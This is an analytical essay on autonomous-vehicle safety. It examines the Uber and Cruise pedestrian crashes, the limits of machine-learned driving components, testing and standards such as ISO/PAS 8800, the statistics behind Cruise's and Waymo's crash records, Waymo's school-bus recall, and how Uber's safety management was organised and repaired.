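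In Tempe, the limit was that the software could not follow an object whose label kept changing, and the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the lanes. In San Francisco, one limit was that the lidar could not see the area next to the bumper, and the triggering condition was a person lying there. Both problems could have been found beforehand, since Uber's operators knew that jaywalkers were a hazard and Cruise knew where it had mounted its sensors.

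ISO published the first version of the standard in 2019, the year after Uber's crash in Tempe, and the current version in 2022, the year before Cruise's crash, so only Cruise could have followed it. Exponent's report does not establish whether Cruise had done this kind of analysis, because Cruise's overall safety systems were outside Exponent's assignment.

### Which mistakes came from learning?

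The investigators did not always record which parts of each system were hand-written and which were learned, so some entries in this table are inferences.

| What went wrong | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian | Probably learned |
| It discarded her earlier positions when her class changed | Written rule |
| It had no goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Written rule |
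| It delayed emergency braking for a second | Written rule |
| Cruise's taxi sped up while the woman was in its lane | Learned prediction, and a planner that relied on it |
| It did not check whether the Nissan might hit her | Design of the planner |
| It lost track of her after the Nissan hit her | Probably learned, with no written rule for a person who vanishes |
| It did not recognise her legs in the side camera | Probably learned |
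| It pulled over after a supposed side impact | Written rule |

Machine learning played a smaller part in these crashes than one might expect. Keeping Herzberg's earlier positions would have helped Uber's software even if it still misclassified her. If Cruise had required its taxis to wait after hitting a possible person, the software's failure to recognise the pedestrian's legs would not have mattered. Good written rules can make up for weak learned parts, as one of Cruise's rules did when the taxi braked for "occupied space" it could not identify.

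Written rules are also much easier to review. Anyone at Uber could have read the rule about discarded positions and asked what would happen to an object whose label kept changing. Nobody caught the problem in time, which was a failure of ordinary engineering, and a safety case that concentrated on artificial intelligence could easily have missed it too.

### What learning changes

A developer cannot review a learned part in that way, because its behaviour comes from its training data. According to Koopman, Cruise had apparently not trained its software on images of legs sticking out from under the car. There was no line of code for ignoring legs that a reviewer could have caught, so to find the gap, an engineer would have had to think of the situation and search the training data for it.

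Learned parts can also make confident predictions in scenes unlike their training data. Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict where people would go. 0.2 seconds after the woman stepped into the crosswalk, the model predicted that she would cross the taxi's lane. The taxi kept accelerating while she was in front of it. The prediction was correct, but the taxi left little room for anything unexpected.

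The taxi could have left that room with a delay of less than two seconds, going by the logged speeds. It would have had to stay at 5.5 mph, its speed when she stepped out, until she left its lane, and then accelerate as it really did. When the Nissan threw her into the taxi's lane, she would have landed nearly 70 feet ahead instead of 21.5 feet. The taxi would have had about 1.8 seconds to start braking and still stop short of her, and its real reaction took about half a second.

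High average accuracy is not enough to show that a learned driver is safe. If a model predicted a million crossings and the pedestrian got stranded in the road in 100 of them, the model could get all 100 wrong and still be right 99.99 percent of the time. To catch this, a developer would have to measure its accuracy on stranded pedestrians separately, and someone would first have to think of grouping those cases.

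Rare events are a particular problem because there are so many kinds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous event, each happening on average once every 100 million miles. A fleet will then meet one every 10,000 miles. After five million miles, roughly what Cruise had driven, it will have met about 500 events, nearly all of different kinds. Even if engineers permanently fixed each kind the first time it appeared, they would remove only about 5 percent of the danger. Halving it would take about 69 million miles.

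Koopman points out that the woman in San Francisco could also have noticed the Nissan and run back in front of the taxi. Fixing the car's response to one sequence of events at a time is slow, whereas a rule such as slowing down near anyone stranded in the road covers many sequences, including ones nobody has imagined.

Finally, updates can undo earlier evidence. When engineers change a written braking rule, they can trace which other parts depend on it, but retraining a network can change its behaviour in any scene, including those it used to handle well. If a fleet drives a million miles a month and gets a newly trained driver every month, it never collects more than a million miles of evidence about any one version. Developers can rerun old scenarios on each new version, but this catches only the mistakes that those scenarios cover.

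### One network from sensors to steering

Exponent called Cruise's prediction model "end-to-end", but it only handled prediction. In end-to-end driving, the developer trains the whole system towards the final driving decision. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field up to June 2026. The simplest end-to-end systems turn camera images directly into steering commands. Many newer systems still produce intermediate results, such as a map of the objects around the car, but their developers train these steps to support the final plan.

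The Tempe crash illustrates the case for training a driving system as a whole. Developers who build perception, prediction and planning separately may improve each part by its own measure and still lose information between them, as Uber's software lost Herzberg's earlier positions. A system trained as a whole might have learned to use those positions, because using them improves the driving.

With a learned driver, the developer loses some ability to see why the car did something. The NTSB could reconstruct second by second how Uber's system classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go, because those were separate, recorded steps. If a single network had produced only steering and braking, investigators would have had the sensor data and the car's actions, but much less information about the steps in between. Systems that produce intermediate results are easier to investigate, provided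 that the developer records those results and the network really uses them.

A driver that learned by imitation has another weakness. It learns from recordings of good human driving, which contain few examples of a car in trouble. If it drifts slightly off course, the view ahead looks less like its training data, so its next decision is likely to be worse, and the errors build up. Developers have tried to correct this by adding artificial mistakes to the training data, so that the network learns to recover.

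Guan and colleagues also criticise open-loop testing, a common way of scoring these systems. The tester replays a recorded drive and measures how far the network's planned path is from the one the human took. The network's decisions never affect what happens next, so the test cannot show whether it would recover from its own mistakes. The score also gives the same error to a path that passes a parked van 30 centimetres wider than the human did and one that passes 30 centimetres closer and would clip the mirror. Closed-loop testing provides much better evidence because the simulated car moves as the network commands, and the network has to deal with the results.

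### What tests, simulation and proofs can support

Scenario tests on a track, with real sensors and brakes, provide good evidence about the situations they stage. They support claims about similar situations only as far as the developer can say what counts as similar for a neural network, which may react to details no human would notice. They are weaker evidence if the network trained on the same scenarios. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) proposes statistical methods that work largely the same way for learned and hand-written software, but warns that learned parts need extra care over overfitting, where a system does well on familiar examples and worse on new ones. A developer can reduce this risk by setting aside test scenarios that its engineers never see during development.

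Developers can use simulation to run thousands of variations of a scenario and to stage crashes that nobody would attempt on a track. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes using AI to invent rare scenarios. Such a tool might well have generated one in which a pedestrian is thrown from one lane into another. It is less certain that the test would have exposed Cruise's fault, because the simulator would have needed to reproduce the lidar data for a person almost touching the car. Simulation is usually better evidence about a car's planning than about its perception.

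Mathematical proof can cover conditions that nobody has tested. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies it to a network that steers from camera images in poor visibility. The method, bound propagation, takes a range of possible inputs and calculates a range that the output must stay within. In an invented example, fog changes a brightness reading to anything between 0.4 and 0.7. The network subtracts 0.5 and replaces negative results with zero, which gives a range of 0 to 0.2. It then multiplies by 5 to get a steering angle, so the angle must lie between 0 and 1 degree for every brightness reading in the original range.

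This is a stronger result than any number of test drives could give, but for a much narrower claim. The calculated range can be wider than the real one, because the method may not account for values that always change together, so a bad result does not prove that the network is dangerous. The engineer also has to describe the disturbance mathematically first, which is feasible for fog, but nobody has a formula for every way a person might look while falling off a car.

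Hazard analysis can help engineers decide what to test. *UniSTPA* (2025) is a framework for analysing end-to-end driving that builds on system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). For each command a system can give, engineers using STPA ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. The method does not depend on how the software makes decisions, so it suits learned drivers. For the command "pull over", one of the first dangers engineers identify should be that somebody is under the car. The analysis can identify that danger but cannot show how often the network will pull over anyway.

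Monitoring can reveal that an assumption is false, as counting jaywalkers would have done for Uber, but only once the car is on the road. A simple written check that runs alongside the network can act sooner. For example, it could keep the car from setting off if the car has tracked a person within a few metres in the last ten seconds and can no longer find them. This check would have held Cruise's taxi in place, because the taxi had last correctly recognised the woman about two seconds before it moved again. Engineers can review such a check by reading it, but it will sometimes stop the car for no reason, and it covers only the dangers they thought to include.

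### ISO/PAS 8800 and its gaps

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, was the first ISO document devoted to this problem for road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is quicker to produce and less settled than a full international standard. It covers the risk that a learned part's output is not good enough, as well as the risk of errors and hardware faults. Developers can use the properties it describes to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It applies to vehicles in series production, so it would probably not have covered Uber's modified test cars.

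Developers use ISO/PAS 8800 together with the two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The battery study needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, but according to the study, a system with complex sensors, which includes any self-driving car, also needs ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says developers should derive requirements for a learned part from several sources, including the range of inputs it will meet and the insufficiencies found in operation. For Uber, using what was found in operation would have meant turning the operators' experience of jaywalkers into a software requirement.

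The main complaint about ISO/PAS 8800 is that it specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* makes this point, but also notes that developers must generate artificial rare scenarios to look for gaps in the data and the model. Leaving the methods open is reasonable while they are changing fast, but two companies could follow the same document and produce evidence of very different quality.

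ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the developer has already turned an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each learned part, such as a maximum error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over.

It is hard to convert an error rate for single frames into a risk of dangerous failure because errors come in clusters. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of camera frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss her five times in a row only once in 10 billion sequences. But if it misses her because she is pushing a bicycle, she will still be pushing it in the next frame, and five misses in a row could happen nearly once in 100. Uber's software misjudged Herzberg for more than five seconds, so a target for single frames would have been a poor measure of the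 danger she was in.

The gaps are wider for newer kinds of model, such as the vision-language-action (VLA) models used in some experimental systems, which combine camera images with language and produce driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers reusable argument structures for these systems. The structures can keep a developer from forgetting a claim, but the developer still has to find the evidence.

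*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined large language models in vehicles and judged that neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor ISO 21448 fully solves the problems they raise. Two of the most pressing were response delays and value alignment, meaning whether the model's behaviour fits what people want. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment. Another problem is that a carmaker may buy the model from a company that trained it for other purposes. The carmaker can test the model and limit what it does, but may have to argue that its car is safe without seeing the model's training data. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

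## Is being safer than human drivers on average enough?

A developer can count how often its cars crash even if it cannot explain why its learned driver acts as it does. Cruise did this in 2023, some months before one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian. It announced that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, 92 percent fewer collisions in which they were the primary contributor, and 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

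### Cruise's first million miles

Cruise drove nearly all of those miles in San Francisco, so it needed to know how often people crash there. The usual national figure was one reported collision per 515,000 miles in 2021, which Cruise rejected for good reasons. It counts a two-car crash once, although the crash involves two drivers. It also leaves out unreported scrapes and includes a lot of driving on much quieter roads than San Francisco's. If the figure covered every collision, someone driving 11,000 miles a year would have one about every 45 years.

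Cruise worked with transport researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech to collect data on 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Those drivers averaged more than one collision every 20,000 miles.

Cruise's sensors detected light touches that a person would never report, so it tried to count only the collisions a human driver would have reported. Its cars had 36 collisions in the million miles. If the human figure was close to one per 20,000 miles, or 50 per million, a 54 percent reduction would leave 23, so Cruise seems to have left out about 13 of the 36 as too slight. This is fair in principle, but counting all 36 would have cut the reduction to 28 percent, so the headline number depended heavily on which collisions Cruise left out.

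Cruise also judged for itself who had contributed most to each collision. IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record* reports that it held its own car mainly responsible for two. In one, the taxi failed to recognise that a van was turning right, and in the other it left too little room for a utility truck when merging. With only two such collisions, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 70 to 99 percent, allowing for chance alone. The injury figure was even less certain, because only one of the 36 collisions, the left-turn crash of June 2022, led to a reported injury, and Cruise had to estimate which of the others could have hurt someone.

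IoT World Today quoted a critic on Twitter who said that ride-hail drivers cover very high mileages and do not represent the typical San Francisco driver. This is a good objection to Cruise's conclusion that it had outperformed "the average human driver in San Francisco by a large margin", though ride-hail drivers are still a reasonable comparison because they do the same job as a robotaxi. Others pointed out that the study ignored taxis that had stalled in the street, which can delay ambulances without causing a collision. NHTSA was already investigating the stalls.

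The October 2023 crash would barely have changed these percentages either. It would have added one collision, with the Nissan driver as the likely primary contributor, and the dragging would have added nothing because it came after the collision.

### How little five million miles can show about deaths

Cruise admitted that its safety record was still gaining statistical power. By the time of the October crash, its cars had driven about five million miles without killing anyone.

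If a fleet kills someone on average *r* times per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/*n*. For a fleet that has driven five million miles without a death, that rate is 3 ÷ 5,000,000, or about 60 deaths per 100 million miles.

A fleet 50 times as deadly as American drivers in general would have at least a 1 in 20 chance of covering that distance without a death. This doesn't mean Cruise's cars were that dangerous, but their clean record was almost no evidence that they were less deadly than human drivers. To bring the upper limit on the death rate down to the human rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, a developer would need about 270 million miles without a death, all with cars that drive about equally well.

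Miles driven with a safety operator are even weaker evidence, because the operator may have prevented crashes the software would have caused. If half of the five million miles had an operator, counting only the other half would double the upper limit for the driverless car to 120 deaths per 100 million miles.

Five million miles of driving provide a good deal of evidence about minor collisions, since human ride-hail drivers would have had at least 250 of them over that distance. Developers sometimes argue that a car that rarely has minor collisions will also rarely have fatal ones. This is plausible for mistakes that cause both, but it fails for a flaw that only shows up in an unusual and dangerous situation. Before the Tempe crash, for example, almost all the collisions in Uber's record were other people running into its cars.

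### Waymo's longer record

Waymo has published the strongest evidence of any developer. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million "rider-only" miles, with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo compares their crash count with that of average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash regardless of who was at fault, which avoids the judgements about blame that Cruise had to make.

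| Outcome | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or worse | About 58 | About 3 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |
| Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened | About 435 | About 78 | 82 percent | 78 to 86 percent |

Waymo published the reductions, and the crash counts are calculated from those and the number of crashes it says it avoided. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark. Even so, the benchmark would probably have to be more than six times too high for Waymo to be no better than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries, and an error that large is hard to believe.

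The result has also held up as Waymo's cars have driven more miles. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. At Waymo's current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 12 serious-injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about two. With so few crashes, chance leaves the true reduction anywhere from 40 to 98 percent. Waymo later reported a 92 percent reduction over 170 million miles, which works out to about three crashes, as does the latest figure. If these estimates are right, Waymo's cars had almost no serious-injury crashes in the most recent 100 million miles, when human drivers would have had about 21.

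The same benchmark implies that human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.7 million miles, and Cruise had one in about five million miles. The comparison is loose because Cruise's city and methods were different, but Cruise had no demonstrated advantage in serious-injury crashes, the outcome that matters most.

Waymo's record does not establish whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Over 271 million miles, drivers at the national average would cause about three deaths, and only about three of Waymo's crashes were serious enough to have been fatal. These numbers are still too small to compare.

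The record also comes mostly from certain places and roads. Austin and Atlanta account for only 11 percent of the miles. According to an earlier version of the data page, Waymo used human crash rates for surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving in 2026 after problems around construction zones, and NHTSA (2026) published the recall that followed.

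The benchmark also includes drunk drivers. If, hypothetically, they drove 2 percent of the miles and caused 30 percent of the serious crashes, sober drivers would have a serious crash rate about 71 percent of the average. Measured against sober drivers, Waymo's safety advantage would fall only from 95 to 93 percent, but a robotaxi 20 percent safer than average would be about 12 percent more dangerous.

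Waymo compiled these figures and supplied the mileage. *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) reported in October that the record was improving but came with caveats. That seems about right, although the caveats are now much less about whether Waymo's cars crash less often than people do and more about conduct that crash counts leave out.

### The school buses

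On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo taxi came out of a side street beside a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in which it judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week.

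Waymo gave the cause in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

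As with Cruise's pullover rule, the car followed a sensible rule for keeping the road clear when it should have stayed still. This is also a real example of an update making earlier evidence out of date, since Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July, a month before it released the faulty software.

Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while looking into a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided to fix it outside the normal release schedule, and by 17 November it had updated every affected car. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the problem and said the fault had caused no collisions.

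By then, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo believed its software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the update.

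The best-documented later case happened in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reflects badly on both the human drivers and Waymo. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and after a fourth car had passed, a staff member in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it.

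The software handled the scene correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. The November fix could not have prevented this error, because it only addressed cases where the software wrongly determined that the car was in the way.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, which is almost three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA had identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said it had finished the fix. The agency kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) noted.

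The fix may have worked better than this suggests. The faulty release was widely in use for about two months before the fix was complete. Almost a year then passed before the query, about nine months of it in term time, and Waymo roughly doubled its weekly mileage over that period. If NHTSA's count runs up to the query and the fix had achieved nothing, about nine in ten incidents should have come after it. Without the total and the dates, nobody can tell whether "a majority" means 55 percent, in which case the rate per mile fell steeply, or 90 percent, in which case it hardly fell.

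Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March." The lack of citations is fairly good evidence for Austin, because cameras on the bus in the January incident recorded cars passing the stop arm, and a pass there has a decent chance of being noticed. It is weaker evidence that the incidents have stopped, because schools were closed for part of that time and the event Waymo identified as the first caused by the fault produced no citation.

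### What a good average cannot excuse

Even if Waymo's crash figures are right, one could object that a total doesn't settle whether a particular act was acceptable. A delivery driver who passes a stopped school bus in Austin gets a $300 ticket, even after 20 years without a crash.

Part of the objection is that the cars broke the law. Waymo noted in its recall filing that its cars could still use their sensors to detect people and avoid collisions while passing a bus. That may make them less dangerous there than a distracted human driver. But a child can run out from in front of the bus, where lidar can't see any better than a person can, and the law requires drivers to stop so that the child's safety doesn't depend on being seen in time.

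Waymo could answer that people break this law too, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in January had human drivers. Waymo might well meet the standard of the average driver, because its car at least stopped. But its conduct suggests that it did not think this was enough. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses before considering a recall, and it recalled the software anyway.

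A fall in total injuries can hide a rise in risk for people who benefit little from the change. In a hypothetical city, robotaxis might cut serious injuries from 100 a year to 40 while injuries to children at bus stops rise from one to three. Nothing in Waymo's published data suggests a general shift of this kind. Waymo (2026) reported in a September post that injury crashes were down 93 percent for pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists. These groups are the most exposed to driving errors, and the fall for pedestrians is strong evidence against such a general shift.

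The pedestrian figure, however, covers everyone on foot, and children near schools are a small part of that group. A Waymo car struck a child near a Santa Monica elementary school in January 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for drop-off time. One collision is not enough to estimate a rate, but a 93 percent reduction for pedestrians overall would be compatible with no reduction for children near schools.

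The objection is strongest when the developer already knows about the fault. Before the fault is found, a developer can honestly say that all driving carries unknown risks and that its total risk is low. Once the fault is known, the developer decides each day whether to keep driving in the conditions that trigger it. Waymo has handled this differently from case to case. After trouble on freeways in 2026, it restricted freeway driving, and began to lift the restriction only once it had understood the causes and started updating the software. For flooded lanes on faster roads, where a car might slow down but not stop, it installed an interim remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In Austin, the January incident happened during the morning school run, so Waymo had evidently not stopped driving at those hours, although the school district had asked it to.

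A good average safety record also doesn't settle whether a company was negligent. A human driver who dragged someone as Cruise's taxi did could not use a safe driving record as a defense. A car cannot be careless in the way a driver can, so the question is whether the company took the precautions a reasonable developer would take. For the school buses, that depends on whether Waymo tested the August release with stopped buses and children getting off, which is about as foreseeable a scene as city driving offers. A low crash rate is some evidence of care in general, just as a hospital's low death rate is some evidence about its surgeons, but neither excuses a specific failure that happened because nobody checked.

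### What waiting costs

Supporters of early deployment reply that human drivers are killing people in the meantime. When Cruise published its million-mile record, it cited a projection by the research institute RAND that deploying self-driving cars when they are only 10 percent safer than the average driver could prevent 600,000 American deaths over 35 years.

The 10 percent accounts for only part of that number. Cruise put road deaths in 2022 at nearly 46,000. A 10 percent cut would save 4,600 lives a year, or about 160,000 over 35 years, even if self-driving cars replaced every human driver on the first day. The rest has to come from cars getting safer after launch. So the argument holds only if early deployment causes that improvement, or at least speeds it up a lot, and if developers fix the faults that deployment reveals. Ignoring a known fault because the average is good would undermine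 the projection.

Waymo can make the argument without a projection. Its cars drive over four million miles a week, and it estimates that they prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, grounding the whole fleet for a month would lead to about four more such crashes. The true number would be somewhat lower, because some passengers would walk, take a bus or stay at home instead of riding with a human driver. The harm would still probably be greater than what the school bus fault has done, since nobody has reported an injury from it. A regulator would find it hard to justify shutting down the service on safety grounds over the buses alone.

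Austin asked for a much narrower pause, covering only school travel hours. The city accounts for about 8 percent of Waymo's miles. If a tenth of Waymo's Austin miles fall in those hours, the pause would lead to about one more serious-injury crash every three years. The 19 illegal passes documented in roughly three months work out to about 60 in a school year. By this rough estimate, the pause would prevent more serious injuries than it caused only if at least one illegal pass in 170 seriously injured a child.

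That figure is high for a car that moves off slowly and can still brake for anyone it sees, so on a simple count of injuries, Waymo may have been right to keep driving. The calculation is shaky, because the district cannot have seen every pass and the share of miles is a guess. It also treats an injury to a child at a bus stop as interchangeable with one to an adult in a car across town, and people who object to averages reject that assumption.

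However, Waymo had options besides pausing its service. Waiting until a bus folds its stop arm delays a car by perhaps a minute and doesn't take any safe driving off the road. Waymo took 18 days from deciding on its software fix to installing it in every car, and it kept the service running throughout. It could also require a second person to agree before remote staff tell a car to pass a bus, which would add a few minutes of waiting. The lives saved by robotaxis are a reason to keep them on the road while the company makes these changes, but not a reason to skip the changes.

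The argument that self-driving cars are acceptable because they are safer on average assumes that the choice is between the cars as they are and human drivers. It holds against a ban or against waiting for a perfect car, but it is much weaker when the developer could cheaply fix a fault and keep the cars on the road.

The argument that being safer on average is not enough works only if the fault is avoidable at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, it would take a car off the road for any repeated offence, even if the car was much safer than the people who would drive instead, and every human driver would fail the same test. The argument also requires some idea of how often the fault occurs, because passing one stopped school bus in 50,000 is much less serious than passing one in 50. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA sought the data needed to work out this rate by telling Waymo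 to state how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

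## Who inside the companies could stop unsafe driving?

A developer that learns of a dangerous fault needs someone who can take its cars off the road, or at least keep them away from the conditions that trigger the fault. At Uber before the Tempe crash, the head of operations was responsible for safety and also ran a testing programme. Cruise kept its driverless cars operating for more than three weeks after the San Francisco crash, and its chief executive defended that decision.

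### The four parts of a safety management system

Safety management systems (SMSs) are long established in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration divides an SMS into four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used these four parts to examine Uber's self-driving unit.

Uber's ban on phones illustrates the four parts of a safety management system. Safety policy covers the ban and who enforces it. Risk management means asking what could go wrong when one person has to watch the road for hours, and whether a ban is enough. Safety assurance means checking camera footage to see whether operators obey. Safety promotion means training operators and making it easy for them to report a colleague or admit that they are struggling.

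| Part | What the NTSB found in March 2018 | What Uber had changed by late 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | No safety plan, and some policies applied only sporadically | Separate phone and disciplinary policies that each operator signed, and a fatigue programme |
| Risk management | Too few backups for software still in development | Volvo's emergency braking left on, and two people in each car |
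| Safety assurance | Supervisors rarely reviewed camera footage | Cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away |
| Safety promotion | Policies bundled in one booklet that operators did not sign item by item | Longer training, yearly recertification and a way to report concerns |

### One manager with two jobs

In March 2018 Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people in five locations. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also assessed those risks.

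Letting the head of operations decide when to stop driving can make sense, because that person knows the routes and shifts and can ground a car with a phone call. But the same person also has to keep the cars running. When Uber took the second person out of its cars in 2017, nobody there had the job of arguing against it, though a safety manager might have lost that argument.

Supervision suffered too. Tempe had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, or about 16 operators each. Watching ten minutes of footage per operator each week would have taken each supervisor less than three hours. Vasquez spent about a third of her last trip looking down, so a sample of that trip would almost certainly have caught her. Nobody knows whether she did the same on earlier shifts, but finding out would have taken Uber little effort.

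Uber also encouraged operators to report each other's violations. No colleague ever reported Vasquez, and after October 2017 she had no colleague in the car.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought that Uber's managers had become complacent in much the same way as the operator, and that the company stopped putting a second person in the car partly because everything was going so well. His interpretation is compatible with Uber's own explanation about the new tablet, since a company is more likely to think one person is enough if the software seldom needs correcting.

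### The email of 13 March 2018

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing-operations group, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software. Miller wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. The Information, a technology news site, published the email in December 2018.

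The former Uber manager also wrote that operators rarely lost their jobs over repeated violations and that several seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). Uber's records give the first claim some support, as the company had kept half of the 18 operators it caught using phones.

His crash figures are harder to interpret. Miller claimed that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February", which would be about 14 times in one month. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, but only for cars that were driving themselves, so Miller may have included damage that happened while people were driving. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) also quoted him as writing that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every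 15,000 miles". On its own, that rate is not shocking, since human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had more than one collision every 20,000 miles in the study Cruise later used, although that figure includes collisions where somebody else hit them.

Miller's account of Uber's response to incidents is more worrying. One test car swerved onto a pavement in Pittsburgh, and he said the company "essentially ignored" this for days until he raised it with other managers. After a near-collision in late 2017, Uber took two weeks to investigate. The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* listed his proposals, which included running fewer cars, putting more than one person in each, and letting lower-level employees shut down testing if they saw a safety problem.

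Miller left Uber three days after sending the email. The Drive reported that executives ignored him, but Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he received a promise to follow up. The Information confirmed his claims with current and former employees, and Uber did not directly address the claims.

Uber could have put two people in each car almost at once by pairing its existing operators and running half as many cars, though it would be unfair to expect a company to rebuild its training in five days. Adding a second person was the change most likely to have saved Herzberg. It would also have reduced Uber's test miles, which was presumably the difficulty.

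The email is also evidence that a manager who believed the programme was dangerous could only try to persuade the executives who ran it. If Uber had already adopted his proposal about shutting down testing, he could have stopped the tests without their agreement.

### What Uber repaired

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, helped lead the external review that followed. The reviewers advised Uber to learn from aviation, nuclear power and shipping, according to The Global Legal Post's *Lawyers report on Uber self-driving safety issues*. They also recommended a safety management system (SMS), senior safety managers and unannounced checks on operators.

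Uber's new safety department took over operator training and operational safety from the operations department, so the teams responsible for them no longer reported to the people who developed and tested the software. Uber also cut the limit on time in the driver's seat from ten hours a shift to four, with a compulsory break after two. Previously, its only guidance to staff about fatigue had been one memo to supervisors.

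The closest match to Miller's proposal was "concern reporting", under which any employee could report a problem and request that testing stop. A request is weaker than the power to stop testing because someone else can refuse it, but it gives employees a recognised way to object and should make a refusal harder to hide. In November 2018 Uber also described an anonymous reporting system that employees were already using, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018).

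In the same article, Joan Claybrook, who had headed NHTSA under President Carter, said that safety had never been Uber's top priority and that the company would have to be serious about its changes. The external reviewers also cautioned, quoting the psychologist James Reason, that a safety culture grows through practical measures and collective learning, and does not spring up "ready-made" from an organisation's near-death experience.

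The NTSB thought that, of all the changes Uber made, the organisational ones might bring the most lasting benefit. This seems right, because a safety department might find new faults, while the software fixes dealt with known ones. The benefit of organisational changes also takes the longest to check. According to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, Uber's director of organisational safety, SanGiovanni, called examining a company's safety culture "really difficult".

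### The unfinished system

In May 2019 Uber told the NTSB that it would need four to five years to fully put its safety management system in place. That November the board recommended that Uber complete the system, including all four of its parts.

Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora in December 2020, about 19 months after describing the plan. If the work was on schedule, it was between a third and two-fifths complete. Testing had by then expanded beyond the one-mile loop. FreightWaves reported that Uber's cars were back on the road in Pittsburgh, Dallas, Washington and Toronto.

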